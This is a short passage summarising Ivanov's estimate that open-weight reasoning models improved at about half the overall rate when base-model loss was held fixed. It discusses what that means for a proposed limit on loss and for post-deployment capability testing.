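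In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held elsewhere, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

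Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit on loss left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Developers would then invest more in both, which could speed up progress from them. But the limit could also slow that progress, because better base models seem to learn more from later training. To cover a model that keeps learning, Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to include repeated tests of what the model can do after deployment.
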